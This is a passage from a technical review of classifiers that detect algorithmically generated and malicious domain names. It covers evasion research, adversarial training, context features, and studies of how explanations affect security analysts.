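The text-message scams in *Gravity Falls* also show how quickly a change of tactics can defeat a detector. The domain names probably all come from one group within a Chinese-linked fraud network, and that group changed its tactics every year from 2022 to 2025. The table gives the share of 3,000 names from each year that each of the four detectors caught.

| Detector | Random strings (2022) | Dictionary words (2023) | Delivery themes (2024) | Toll and government themes (2025) |
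|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy measure | 5.0% | 0.7% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Exp0se, fixed string rules | 91.7% | 1.5% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| LSTM | 0.2% | 0.4% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| DGAD, a convolutional network | 91.2% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Exp0se, which applies fixed thresholds for entropy, consonants and length, did far better than either network on the themed names. This is weak evidence for simple rules, because the scores don't count false positives. A rule that flagged half of all long names, including harmless ones, would also catch half of these.

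The networks were old public tools that nobody had retrained on scam names. The LSTM caught almost none of the random strings, which LSTMs can normally detect easily, so it does not represent neural classifiers well. The study is therefore weak evidence about which kind of classifier would perform better after retraining.

It recommends string rules for random names and, for the rest, information such as the message text and hosting provider. It also mentions that Claude could identify the common themes, but this was an informal observation, not a test.

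### Names designed to look harmless

Attackers can also target the classifier itself. Two 2019 papers used domain generators to test how much this would matter. *Detection of Algorithmically Generated Domain Names used by Botnets*, by Spooren, Preuveneers and colleagues, describes a generator built to exploit FANCI's features. *CharBot*, by Peck, Nie and colleagues, describes one that needs no knowledge of the classifier and produces names that closely resemble those of real websites.

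Peck and colleagues tested both generators on FANCI, the random forest from Sivaguru and colleagues' study, and an LSTM. They trained each classifier twice, once with popular websites as the benign names and once with names from real traffic. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column gives the rates when the classifiers had also trained on 100,000 CharBot names.

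| Classifier | Benign training names | Ordinary generated names | Spooren's generator | CharBot | CharBot after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANCI | Popular websites | 74% | 2% | 3% | 22% |
| Sivaguru's forest | Popular websites | 95% | 22% | 28% | 64% |
| LSTM | Popular websites | 99% | 13% | 16% | 81% |
| FANCI | Real traffic | 74% | 47% | 21% | 48% |
| Sivaguru's forest | Real traffic | 97% | 62% | 61% | 86% |
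| LSTM | Real traffic | 99% | 38% | 32% | 82% |

Both kinds of classifier failed badly. Before retraining, Sivaguru's forest caught more evasive names than the LSTM, although the LSTM was better on ordinary ones. The two forests differ as much from each other as forests do from networks, so the choice of features matters a great deal here too.

Retraining helped, but Peck and colleagues judged it not enough, because a false positive rate of 1% is too high for practical use. At 0.1%, with popular websites as the benign names, the retrained LSTM caught 55% of CharBot's names and the retrained forest only 2%. With benign names from real traffic, the figures were 53% and 43%. They concluded that any classifier that uses only the domain name may be inherently vulnerable. Some other entries in their results are faulty (one detection rate falls when the threshold becomes more lenient), but the pattern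 is consistent enough to trust.

The 2020 study seemed to reverse these findings. Its classifiers learned from failed lookups instead of website names and caught most of the evasive names at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Classifier | Spooren's generator | CharBot |
|---|---|---|
| FANCI | 98.9% | 94.3% |
| LSTM | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| Convolutional network | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| B-ResNet | 93.7% | 92.1% |

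FANCI did best on both, including the generator built to fool it. The researchers' explanation was that names imitating popular websites don't look much like harmless failed lookups. That is probably right, but the shortcuts may account for much of the result. Names from these generators have one dot, far fewer than the university's benign lookups, so FANCI could have flagged them by dot count without detecting anything unusual in the letters.

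The 2024 study supports this reading. Its label-only network, which receives no dots or suffixes, missed 74% of the names from Spooren's generator. The threshold may differ from the 2020 test's, but that could hardly explain such a large change. FANCI's strong result should therefore not count as evidence that its letter-based features are hard to evade.

### What adversarial training restored

In 2024, Drichel and colleagues implemented 32 attacks, assuming the most capable attacker possible, one who knows every weight in the network. Nineteen of the attacks made the label-only network miss nearly 100% of malicious names. An LSTM and a convolutional network had similar weaknesses.

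Their defence was adversarial training, which repeatedly generates domain names that evade the current version of the network and adds them to its training data. Peck and colleagues retrained only once on a fixed list, which prepares the network only for the names on that list. The 2024 version also trains on altered internal representations that no real name could produce. This combination worked better on average than either part alone.

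| Test names | Missed before hardening | Missed after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| First generator based on a gap in the training data | 99.9% | 40.0% |
| Second generator based on a gap in the training data | 96.0% | 2.4% |
| MaskDGA, an earlier test generator | 78% | 48% |
| DeepDGA, an earlier test generator | 25% | 18% |
| KhaosDGA, an earlier test generator | 79% | 80% |
| Spooren's generator | 74% | 74% |
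| Hardest attack with full knowledge of the network | Over 99% | 96% |

Drichel and colleagues found the gaps listed in the first two rows by studying the names their attacks produced. The hardened network resisted both generators without having trained on either, which is particularly encouraging. Attributions had not revealed these gaps in the earlier work on shortcuts, so attacking a classifier can find faults that explaining it misses.

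The other rows show that the protection is uneven, with no benefit against Spooren's generator or KhaosDGA. These rows come from the first of five copies of the network. They may understate the benefit, because the first two copies ended up weaker than the other three against some attacks. Drichel and colleagues advise retesting every hardened network before using it.

Hardening did not reduce ordinary accuracy. On 373 million failed lookups from Siemens, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the average detection rate rose from 69.0% to 73.3%. On the 27 families that were new since training, it rose from 75.8% to 80.5%, with improvements on 21 of them. Training on difficult names seems to keep the network from relying too heavily on quirks of its training data.

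Counting flags per machine can still work with a miss rate of 96%. If the laptop's first 411 lookups fail and the network flags 4% of them, it flags about 16, well above a threshold of five. That margin could shrink if errors cluster or an attacker uses a shorter list. Drichel and colleagues note that an attacker with unlimited freedom will eventually produce names that are indistinguishable from harmless ones. No name-only classifier of either kind should flag those.

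Nobody seems to have hardened FANCI or EXPLAIN by training them on evasive domain names. Most of the attacks that generate such names use gradients, which a random forest does not have. A developer could still train a forest on names generated to evade a neural network, but those names would target a different model.

### Do published features help attackers?

Attackers can use a feature-based classifier's published list of features to evade it. Spooren and colleagues did this with a generator that cut FANCI's detection rate to 2% when the benign training names were popular websites.

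But keeping the features secret would not have helped much. The same names cut the LSTM's detection rate to 13%, even though an LSTM has no list of features to publish. CharBot lowered detection about as much without using any information about its targets. Names that fool one classifier often fool others, so attackers can also test names on a model of their own. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez, who reviewed research up to 2025, describe an arms race in which generators are now optimised to deceive detectors.

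Drichel and colleagues published their attacks together with the code for hardening a network against them. They defend this openness with the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They argue that a defender has the network's weights and can use both the attacks and the code, while an attacker rarely has access to the weights of a deployed model.

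This argument is strong for defenders who retrain, but publication can make things worse for those who don't. An attacker can easily add "www." to a name the day the shortcut becomes public, while every security team that uses a vulnerable classifier has to train and test a replacement.

Named features make a weakness easier to repair, because a developer can delete the exploitable feature and retrain the forest. The developer of a neural network has to change the training data or the input and then check whether the weakness is gone. A security team can also publish its features without publishing the trained forest, the alert threshold or its list of trusted local names. An attacker would then know what the classifier measures, but not which combinations of values it flags.

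## Does the answer change when the classifier sees more than the name?

The 411 names that the infected laptop fails to find have no address, certificate or registration record, so a classifier can use only their letters and the laptop's behavior. The 412th name exists, so the classifier can also look up its creation date, registrar and server.

In the best direct comparison, evidence beyond the domain name cut deep learning's accuracy lead over feature-based classifiers from 7 percentage points to between 1 and 2.5. But that comparison covers many kinds of malicious domains, not just algorithmically generated ones.

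### What the records contain

Every DNS answer carries a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds a resolver may keep the answer before asking again. A certificate is a file that a server presents to prove it controls its name. Passive DNS databases collect answers from sensors near many resolvers and show which names have shared a server.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | An invented example of a reason |
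|---|---|---|
| Failed lookups | The office resolver's log | This laptop had 411 failed lookups in ten minutes |
| Addresses and TTL | DNS answers | The name leads to one address, and the answer expires in a minute |
| Registration | The registrar's record | Someone registered the name two days ago |
| Certificate | The server itself | The server signed its own certificate |
| Hosting | Passive DNS | Nine blocklisted names use the same server |

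Unlike the results of EXPLAIN's randomness tests, these reasons are ones an analyst can check in a record outside the classifier, and it is usually clear why they matter. For example, a botmaster who expects defenders to block a name has little reason to buy it years before using it.

Some context features are just as obscure, though. Hranický, Horák and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting the Hook*, trained classifiers on 143 named features of 432,572 popular domains and 68,353 phishing domains. The best, the boosted-tree method LightGBM, reached an F1 of 0.977. According to SHAP, its three most influential features were the number of DNS records with a TTL of 100 seconds or less, a score for how often criminals abuse the suffix, and the domain's age. The fourth was a numeric code for the registrar's name, which a reader can't interpret until someone translates it back.

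The average registration feature had almost twice the influence of the average name feature (0.26 against 0.14). But there were 24 registration features and about 43 name features, so the two groups had about the same total influence.

Domain age may also be a shortcut in this test, because popular websites have had years to become popular. A bakery that opened its website last week would have a new domain, just as a phishing site would. New names are also mostly harmless. Seweryn, Białczak and Chytry-Trzeciak (2026), in *BadDomains*, counted 248,318 new names under Poland's .pl suffix over 132 days, and only 377 of them, about one in 660, were known phishing domains. A recent registration date is easy to understand, but it is weak evidence on its own.

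### A random forest that reads DNS traffic

EXPOSURE, a detector from 2011, computes 24 features of each domain from recorded DNS traffic. Nine describe TTL values, seven describe when machines look up the domain, and six describe the answers, such as the number of distinct addresses. Only two describe the name, measuring the share of it that is digits and the share taken up by its longest meaningful word.

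Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning DGA Detectors from DNS Traffic Data*, rebuilt this system and used SHAP to explain its classifications. They recorded traffic in January 2021 and kept only names that resolved and appeared in either Alexa's ranking or DGArchive, which left 25,882 benign and 177,152 malicious domains. They compared five non-neural learning methods and found a random forest and AdaBoost, another tree method, the most consistent. All five did worse on a day with very few malicious names. Piras and colleagues published the results as curves without exact scores, so their random forest is hard to compare with other detectors.

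The number of distinct addresses was the most influential feature in both tree methods, and a low number pushed their verdicts towards malicious. The other methods had the same data but gave this feature much less weight and relied more on TTL values.

The address count may measure popularity more than malice. The benign names came from a ranking of popular websites, which often use many servers, while a small company's website may have only one. An attacker could probably also raise the count without renting more servers, by adding address records that point to other people's servers.

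TTL features caused many of the errors. The forest classified fgc.es as benign although DGArchive lists it. Its address count and lack of meaningful words counted towards a malicious classification, but its TTL values outweighed them. Piras and colleagues conclude that relying on nine TTL features is dangerous, because attackers can set TTL values freely.

The label for fgc.es, however, could be wrong. Only 17,576 three-letter combinations exist under each suffix, so a DGA that produces such short names will soon generate some that ordinary organisations own. SHAP shows why the forest's prediction differed from the label, but someone still has to check which was right.

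Piras and colleagues also suggest a security policy of allowing names in which 20% to 40% of the characters are digits. They read too much into their plot, which shows how the forest responded to 1,000 malicious names. Most ordinary names contain no digits.

### Naming the family from its traffic

Ramnit, Dircrypt and Hesperbot generate names that are nearly impossible to tell apart, but the malware may still behave differently on the network. AlSabeh, Friday and colleagues argue in *Effective DGA Family Classification using a Hybrid Shallow and Deep Packet Inspection* that name features fail to distinguish families, and they add traffic features.

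Researchers ran 1,311 malware samples from 50 families in an isolated environment and recorded each sample's traffic for 10 to 30 minutes. A programmable network switch counted the addresses each machine contacted and the DNS requests it made, and timed the gaps between packets and between failed lookups. Some families wait a few seconds between lookups and others less than a millisecond. For each failed lookup, the switch also recorded simple features of the domain name, such as its length, its suffix and how common its letter pairs are in English.

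| Classifier | Accuracy after one failed lookup | Accuracy after eight |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| Support vector machine | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron (neural) | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| Logistic regression | 71.6% | 76.4% |

The forest beat the neural network by about five points at both stages. The test set had about 262 samples, a fifth of the total, so five points is only about 13 samples. AlSabeh and colleagues suggest that the neural network needed more training data. As in the NIOM-DGA comparison, the network received the same named features as the forest instead of raw characters.

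The test also does not show how much the traffic features helped, because AlSabeh and colleagues did not run the classifiers without them. An office network may delay packets differently from the isolated environment, which could make the timing features less reliable. The researchers could not compare accuracy with EXPLAIN, since the data sets for name-only classifiers contain no traffic, but they did compare speed. The switch extracted its name features in about 3 microseconds, while EXPLAIN's code took about 9 milliseconds on an ordinary computer.

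### Trees against networks on the same domains

The most informative comparison comes from *MANTIS* (Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues, 2025), a system for finding domains that attackers register. Each day it starts from about 3,000 newly found malicious domains, looks up their servers in passive DNS, and collects the other domains that recently used those servers. This produces a graph that links domains to addresses.

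A graph neural network then classifies each domain. Every domain and address starts with its own list of features, and each layer combines that list with the lists of neighbouring domains and addresses. With three layers, a domain's final list includes information from up to three links away.

Deniz and colleagues compared this network with a random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost. The table gives the accuracy of the best tree method in each row.

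| Features | Best tree method | Graph neural network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 86.8% | 93.8% | 7.0 |
| Hosting only | 94.5% | 96.7% | 2.2 |
| Both | 95.7% | 98.2% | 2.5 |

The neural network's reported accuracy does not fit its other scores. Its precision of 98.4%, recall of 94.1% and false positive rate of 1.2% imply an accuracy of about 96.7%, while the same calculation matches the reported accuracy in the other rows. The network's lead over the trees is only about one point if the accuracy is the misprint. If the recall is wrong instead, the lead is 2.5 points and the network makes fewer than half as many errors as the trees. The lead shrinks in both cases.

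Part of the graph neural network's lead comes from using information about each domain's neighbours, while the tree methods used only the domain's own features. When Deniz and colleagues gave a feature-based classifier numbers summarising each domain's position in the graph, its accuracy with name features rose from 86.8% to 90.9%, which closed more than half of the gap.

Other studies suggest that neural networks keep an advantage when their input includes information missing from a table of features. *Comparing Deep Neural Networks and Machine Learning for Detecting Malicious Domain Name* (2024) found that networks clearly beat traditional methods on newly registered domains. Its best model combined a language model that processes the characters with a small network for the numeric features, and reached an F1 of 86.5%.

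Deep learning can now match or beat boosted trees on tabular data. *TabArena* (2025) found this when it compared 16 models on 51 small and medium-sized tables from many fields. The two approaches can also work together. Polišenský's thesis on detecting malicious domains, *Porovnání klasifikačních metod pro účely detekce maligních domén* (2025), combined several kinds of classifier and reached an F1 of 0.980 for malware, using 176 features.

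Neural networks do not reliably outperform well-tuned tree methods on tables of domain records. The choice of tree method can matter more. In the phishing study by Hranický and colleagues, LightGBM's F1 score was 3.5 points higher than a random forest's on the same features.

### The costs of context

Some of the most useful records contain personal data. BadDomains, the Polish system, uses the names, postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers of people who register domains. Seweryn and colleagues kept this data inside the registry's own network, and they consider it practically impossible, for legal reasons, to test the system on other registries' data. They also withheld the full list of 224 features to keep criminals from studying it, which makes the system hard for outsiders to check.

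AlSabeh and colleagues reduce the privacy problem by sending only the computed features from the switch to a server. But the switch still has to monitor every machine's traffic and read the names in DNS responses, which encrypted DNS would hide.

Context also takes time to collect, and the time varies a lot. The switch can observe eight failed lookups in well under a minute, even if the malware waits a few seconds between them. MANTIS detected new malicious domains an average of 3 days and 17 hours after they first appeared in passive DNS. VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security scanners, took more than eight days. But even MANTIS is too slow to stop a botmaster who registers a name at night and uses it in the morning.

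Other records are missing. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, examined 1.52 million malicious domains from the first five months of 2026. About one in ten had no usable creation date, and about 12% had no address in passive DNS. MANTIS fills such gaps with a weighted average from the five closest domains in its graph. This may improve accuracy, but an analyst could then read that a domain receives few lookups when that figure comes from its neighbours.

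A domain's age only helps the classifier if attackers use the domain soon after registering it. Scanners flagged about 30% of the attackers' domains within a week of registration and half within 60 days, but a tenth went unflagged for more than 403 days. These figures measure when scanners noticed the domains, so some attacks probably began earlier. Deniz and colleagues describe one attacker who registered map-findmy.app on 2 October 2022 and waited six weeks to use it.

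Mashood and Nabeel could not measure longer waits because they counted almost every malicious domain at least three years old as a hijacked legitimate site. Hijacked sites are hard to detect from context because they have a long history and a respectable owner. When Deniz and colleagues included hijacked sites and pages on free hosting services in their test, the false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 4.55%.

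Hosting is harder to fake than a TTL value, but attackers can hide behind large providers. Deniz and colleagues found that attackers had already used over 80% of a day's malicious addresses in the previous week, which makes shared servers a useful clue. But 43% of the attackers' domains in the 2026 study used Cloudflare, which also serves a huge number of legitimate sites.

Classifiers that use context beyond the name are also vulnerable to changes in the data. BadDomains' F1 fell from 0.79 in its first evaluation to 0.17 after deployment. Phishing's share of new .pl names had dropped from 0.85% to 0.15%, and criminals increasingly put their pages on subdomains, which registration records do not show. Adjusting the alert threshold to the recent share of phishing raised F1 to 0.30.

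Even so, the system was useful. Over the last 110 days it found 59 of 242 phishing domains, 47 of them before any other source, and raised 94 false alarms. Analysts reviewed every alert before anyone blocked a domain, and they could easily keep up with fewer than two alerts a day.

### What carries over to names alone

These results are little evidence of whether EXPLAIN or M-ResNet is better at classifying domains from their names alone. Deniz and colleagues, Hranický and colleagues and Seweryn and colleagues all studied domains that exist, mostly with names that people chose to deceive others. For a failed lookup, the hosting and registration columns in their tables would be empty. A fair test would record the failed lookups of infected and healthy machines and give both classifiers the same counts and timings for each machine.

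The studies suggest that new evidence can matter more than a new type of model. In the comparison by Deniz and colleagues, adding hosting features to the tree methods raised accuracy by 8.9 points, while replacing the tree methods with a graph neural network raised it by 7.0 points on name features. An analyst can use the same evidence without retraining anything. If either EXPLAIN or M-ResNet flags most of the laptop's 411 failed lookups, the analyst can check the 412th name's registration date, and a date of last night would support the alert from either classifier.

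## Do explanations help analysts find false alarms and missed malware?

Nobody seems to have tested whether showing security analysts which features led to a verdict helps them judge alerts about generated domain names. When Drichel and colleagues introduced EXPLAIN in 2021, they wrote that analysts "potentially benefit" from this information when looking for false positives and false negatives, but their experiments measured classifiers and involved no analysts.

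The closest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of security alert. In those experiments, explanations mostly improved people's overall accuracy, but they could also make people more likely to accept a wrong verdict. There is better evidence that explanations help developers find faults in the classifier.

### Where an attribution enters the work

Most security operations centres divide their analysts into tiers, as Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) describe in *Too Much to Trust?*. Tier 1 decides whether an alert is real and how serious it is, and tier 2 investigates the alerts that tier 1 passes on. Tier 3 searches for intrusions that raised no alert and refines the detection rules.

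When an alert flags a domain name, the tier 1 analyst finds the machine that looked it up, checks the machine's other lookups and searches for a harmless cause. An attribution helps most with that search, because it shows which features a harmless cause would have to explain. A name that the classifier wrongly labels benign raises no alert, so usually only a tier 3 analyst would have reason to read its attribution.

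Explanations for analysts have to be short. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day for each centre, of which 62% go unread. If each of the remaining 1,456 alerts came with an explanation that took seven seconds to read, analysts would have nearly three more hours of work a day.

### A false alarm, worked through

This invented example uses real features from FANCI and EXPLAIN. A program at an engineering company looks up gfkmstnrw.de, and the lookup fails. The classifier is the small invented decision tree used earlier to explain SHAP. It checks whether the longest run of consonants exceeds four and whether the vowel ratio is below 0.25. The name has nine consonants in a row and no vowels, so it scores 0.90 and triggers an alert. SHAP attributes +0.60 to the run of consonants and +0.20 to the vowel ratio.

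These are the same credits that the Conficker name mwkwhvkdpp.info received. Both names get the same answers to the tree's two questions, so TreeSHAP has to give them the same explanation. That explanation can't show the analyst which name is malicious, but it does suggest what to look for. People often make names without vowels from initials, and NRW is the usual abbreviation for the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia.

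The analyst searches the company's old contracts and finds an institute with these initials that has since changed its name. The log shows that one machine has looked up this name every 15 minutes for months, whereas a DGA would have produced many different names. The analyst concludes that a monitoring program still has the institute's old address in its settings, closes the alert and adds the name to the list of trusted local names. This machine would reach five flagged lookups within an hour, so an alert threshold should count different names instead of lookups.

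The attribution saved very little time here, because anyone can see that the name has no vowels. It would help more with EXPLAIN's 76 features, where the obvious oddity may not be what drove the score. If the attribution had shown that the suffix contributed most to the score, the analyst would know that the institute's initials did not explain the verdict.

Some false alarms are harder to resolve this way. The DRIFT detector wrongly flagged hexieshaanxi, for example, and neither of the tree's two questions would reveal anything suspicious in it. A heatmap could show which letters DRIFT relied on, but the analyst would still have to recognise Shaanxi as a Chinese province.

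### Missed malware, worked through

In a second invented case, malware on a laptop joins English words into domain names. The laptop makes 40 failed lookups in ten minutes, each for a different name, and the same tree scores all of them. The table shows five of the names, without their suffixes.

| Failed lookup | Vowel ratio | Longest run of consonants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| silverbridge | 0.33 | 3 | 0 |
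| bridgetable | 0.36 | 2 | 0 |
| tablewinter | 0.36 | 2 | 0 |
| wintersilver | 0.33 | 2 | 0 |
| nightbridge | 0.27 | 5 | 0.30 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labels every domain name benign, so counting flagged names per machine doesn't help either.

Near misses are one way to find the laptop. Nightbridge scores 0.30, three times the average for the tree's training names. Its run of five consonants (ghtbr) has a SHAP value of +0.38, and its vowel ratio has a value of −0.18. The run occurs only because "night" ends in three consonants and "bridge" begins with two, so a tier 3 analyst might wonder whether a program joined the words. But harmless names greatly outnumber malicious ones, so a list of all near misses would be very long. Reviewing only machines with several near misses would be more practical.

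The other way is to list the machines that looked up the largest number of different non-existent names. This laptop would be near the top, and the repeated words are easy to spot once the names are side by side. The attributions for the four names that scored 0 are almost uninformative, at about −0.05 for each feature, but a developer can see from them that the classifier judged these names entirely on letter patterns that ordinary English words satisfy. The strongest evidence is the repetition of "bridge" and "table" across names, which a name-only classifier cannot use because it scores each name separately.

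### A screen designed for analysts

Drichel and Meyer proposed a display that would combine this evidence in two views, one of the whole network and one of a single machine. Both list the domain names with a heatmap over the characters, the number of times each name was looked up, and the verdicts of three classifiers (one that reads only the registered label, one that reads the full name and one that names the DGA family). Another panel shows how many names from each machine the classifiers labelled malicious.

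An analyst could also see which group of similar explanations a name belongs to, and a simple pattern that matches every name in the group. For the first laptop in this report, one pattern could replace hundreds of separate explanations. Names matching that pattern on another machine could reveal a second infection.

The display needs to know which machine looked up each domain name, although the classifiers do not. Drichel and Meyer point out that the company running the network will normally have this information, even if an outside firm does the classification. They illustrated the display with mock data and left its evaluation for later. Their heatmaps explain a neural network, so even a successful trial of the display would not show whether analysts do better with named features.

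Zytek and colleagues provide the only report from a DGA project with real analysts. Their analysts preferred the raw DNS logs to features such as the number of failed lookups, though this preference emerged during the project and not in a controlled test. The researchers found that the hard part was tracing each feature value back to the log lines that produced it, so that an explanation such as "411 failed lookups" would link to the 411 names. Tracing is simple for a count but harder for a feature such as average randomness, which depends a little on every name.

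### What practitioners say they want

In interviews, practitioners tend to welcome explanations in principle, but they often want to learn about something other than the model. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners recruited in 2021 and 2022. Fifteen thought highlighting the features behind a verdict would help, although only three had used a tool that did so. Ten wanted to use explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine to understand the attack.

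One participant compared a machine-learning alert to a car's "check engine light", which signals a problem but not what to do about it. Participants wanted to know what had happened in similar cases and which addresses to block. Some feared that a wrong explanation would persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Participants worried more about false alarms than about missed attacks, because customers drop a tool that raises too many false alarms, whereas other tools may catch an attack that one tool misses.

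Participants did not always find hand-written detection rules easier to interpret than machine learning. When a colleague had written a complex rule, they sometimes had to find that colleague and ask what it meant. The same could happen with a feature-based classifier when the security team using it did not design its features.

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24. They note that Alahmadi and colleagues had already stressed that alerts should be reliable, explainable and useful in context. Rastogi's participants wanted a short summary, known signs of an attack and the next steps to take. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations," one said. Participants rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions, the usual way to present SHAP, during live work.

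Participants were also willing to accept explained verdicts from a less accurate model, as long as the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. They may sensibly prefer verdicts they can check, or a good explanation may keep them from noticing a wrong verdict. Interviews can't show which is true.

The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reaches a similar view of what analysts need. The main barriers it lists include poor integration with existing tools, explanations that don't match the concepts analysts work with, and delays during live investigations.

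### What happened when researchers tested people

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few experiments have examined how trust signals change analysts' decisions. Four recent experiments address closely related questions, but none used domain names.

The largest study is a randomised trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the AI agent in the trial. Each of 167 outside security analysts classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as phishing. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts with short written reasons, and the emails that the agent labelled malicious came first. The third group got the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had ordered them.

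The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created errors by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible reasons from other emails. Each analyst received one false alarm and one missed attack created this way. The table compares the share of correct judgments in the first two groups.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts without AI | Analysts with verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
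| Malicious | Right | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | Right | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless | Wrong (false alarm) | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious | Wrong (missed attack) | 83% | 54% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. The agent's verdicts and reasons did not help analysts recognise false alarms, and they made analysts much worse at catching attacks the agent had missed. Each analyst saw one email of each kind, so the last row means that about 26 of 56 analysts missed the attack with the agent's help, compared with about 9 of 52 without it.

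However, Bono had told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, so an analyst with no other evidence would do best to accept them. But most analysts without AI found enough evidence in the email to recognise the attack. Those with AI seem to have looked less carefully once they had a reassuring verdict and a reason for it. The trial cannot show how much the agent's reasons contributed to this, because no group saw the verdicts without them.

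In Bono's main calculation, analysts who review only the emails that the agent flags still find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI. About 83% of this gain came from the shorter queue, and 17% from seeing the verdicts and reasons. For DGA alerts, this suggests that a security team should rank machines well before it works on explaining individual names.

Bono concludes that asking analysts to review emails the agent considers harmless has little value. Analysts could instead check a sample of these emails without seeing the agent's verdict. The group without AI caught 83% of the attacks the agent had supposedly missed, but also wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails the agent had classified correctly. A team that wants to find malware its DGA classifier misses could check a sample of machines in the same way.

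Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, compared verdicts with and without explanations. They gave 57 people with some background in AI the same 20 alerts about attacks on drones. A third of them saw only the detector's verdict. Another third could also use a dashboard with SHAP values, examples of changes that would alter the verdict, and a tool for trying out changes. The rest could question a language model that had access to the same information. The detector was a tree-based classifier, so the explanations resembled those that EXPLAIN could provide.

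| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Decisions that agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the detector was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations raised accuracy mainly by making people agree with the detector more often. Nguyen and colleagues chose the 20 alerts so that the detector was right about 14 of them. Someone who accepted every verdict would therefore have been correct 70% of the time. People with a dashboard were correct only 74% of the time, and people with the chat 71%.

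The last row matters most for finding false alarms and missed attacks. People who had correctly disagreed with the detector usually changed their minds after using the explanations, most often when a language model rewrote the explanations in fluent prose. Nguyen and colleagues included cases where the detector was confident but wrong, so that people could not rely on its confidence alone. The participants were not professional analysts, who might be harder to persuade.

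*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
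| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The difference between the last two styles was not statistically significant. Written reasons were the fastest to use, but the less experienced participants sometimes accepted them without question. Explanations of what would change the verdict took the most effort, and participants seem to have used that effort to test the AI's logic.

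That style would suit domain names well because they are quick to alter and score again. But Rajhans did not include a group without explanations, so the study can rank the styles but can't show that any of them is better than no explanation. Rajhans also does not report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tests an assistant that leaves the decision to the person without recommending an answer. It suggests which groups of data to examine for an intrusion alert and uses SHAP to show evidence for and against each possible type of attack. Thirteen non-experts were 21.1% more accurate with the assistant and took 24% less time. The study tested the assistant as a whole, so SHAP may have contributed only part of the gain.

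Overall, the experiments favour showing people evidence they can test over giving them a verdict with a justification. A DGA alert could show the domain names, the machine's other lookups and the features that count for and against malware, then reveal the classifier's verdict only after the analyst has made a first judgment. Nobody has tested this with DGA alerts. Nguyen and colleagues also found that people often abandon a correct first judgment anyway.

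Accepting the classifier's verdicts would also do more harm in DGA detection than in these experiments. In Bono's trial, 80% of the "malicious" verdicts were correct. The earlier calculation from Drichel and Meyer's field test showed that more than 97% of alarms may be false if a classifier flags single names on a real network. An explanation that makes such alarms more convincing would be harmful, unless the team has first removed most of them by counting flags per machine.

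A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could give analysts failed lookups from infected and healthy machines, including some that the classifier gets wrong. One group would see only the lookups, a second would also see the verdict, a third would see the verdict with a feature list, and a fourth would see the verdict with a heatmap. Comparing the last two groups would show whether a feature-based classifier is more useful to analysts. Researchers would need to measure how many of the classifier's mistakes the analysts catch, as well as their overall accuracy, because accuracy can rise even as they catch fewer mistakes.

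### Why developers benefit more

*SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, separates the goal of helping a model's users from that of helping its designers verify it. Drichel and colleagues similarly wrote in 2021 that analysts might benefit from EXPLAIN but that developers "heavily profit" from being able to change its features.

Developers are in a much better position than analysts to use an attribution. They usually know the correct label, so they can start from the mistakes, compare thousands of explanations to see whether an error is systematic, then change the classifier and measure the result. An analyst has one machine and a few minutes, and does not know whether the verdict is right. Drichel and Meyer used attributions to find the hyphen count that EXPLAIN needed for the Redyms family, but they did so by studying many names whose true family they already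 knew.

Attributions have also exposed systematic errors in phishing detection. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained three open language models to separate spam and phishing from legitimate email, then used SHAP to see which words had influenced the best model's mistakes. In one case, the model labelled a security newsletter legitimate, although the data set listed it as spam, because "Security" and "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". From cases like this, Bobe and colleagues concluded that the model treated a professional style as a sign of legitimacy.

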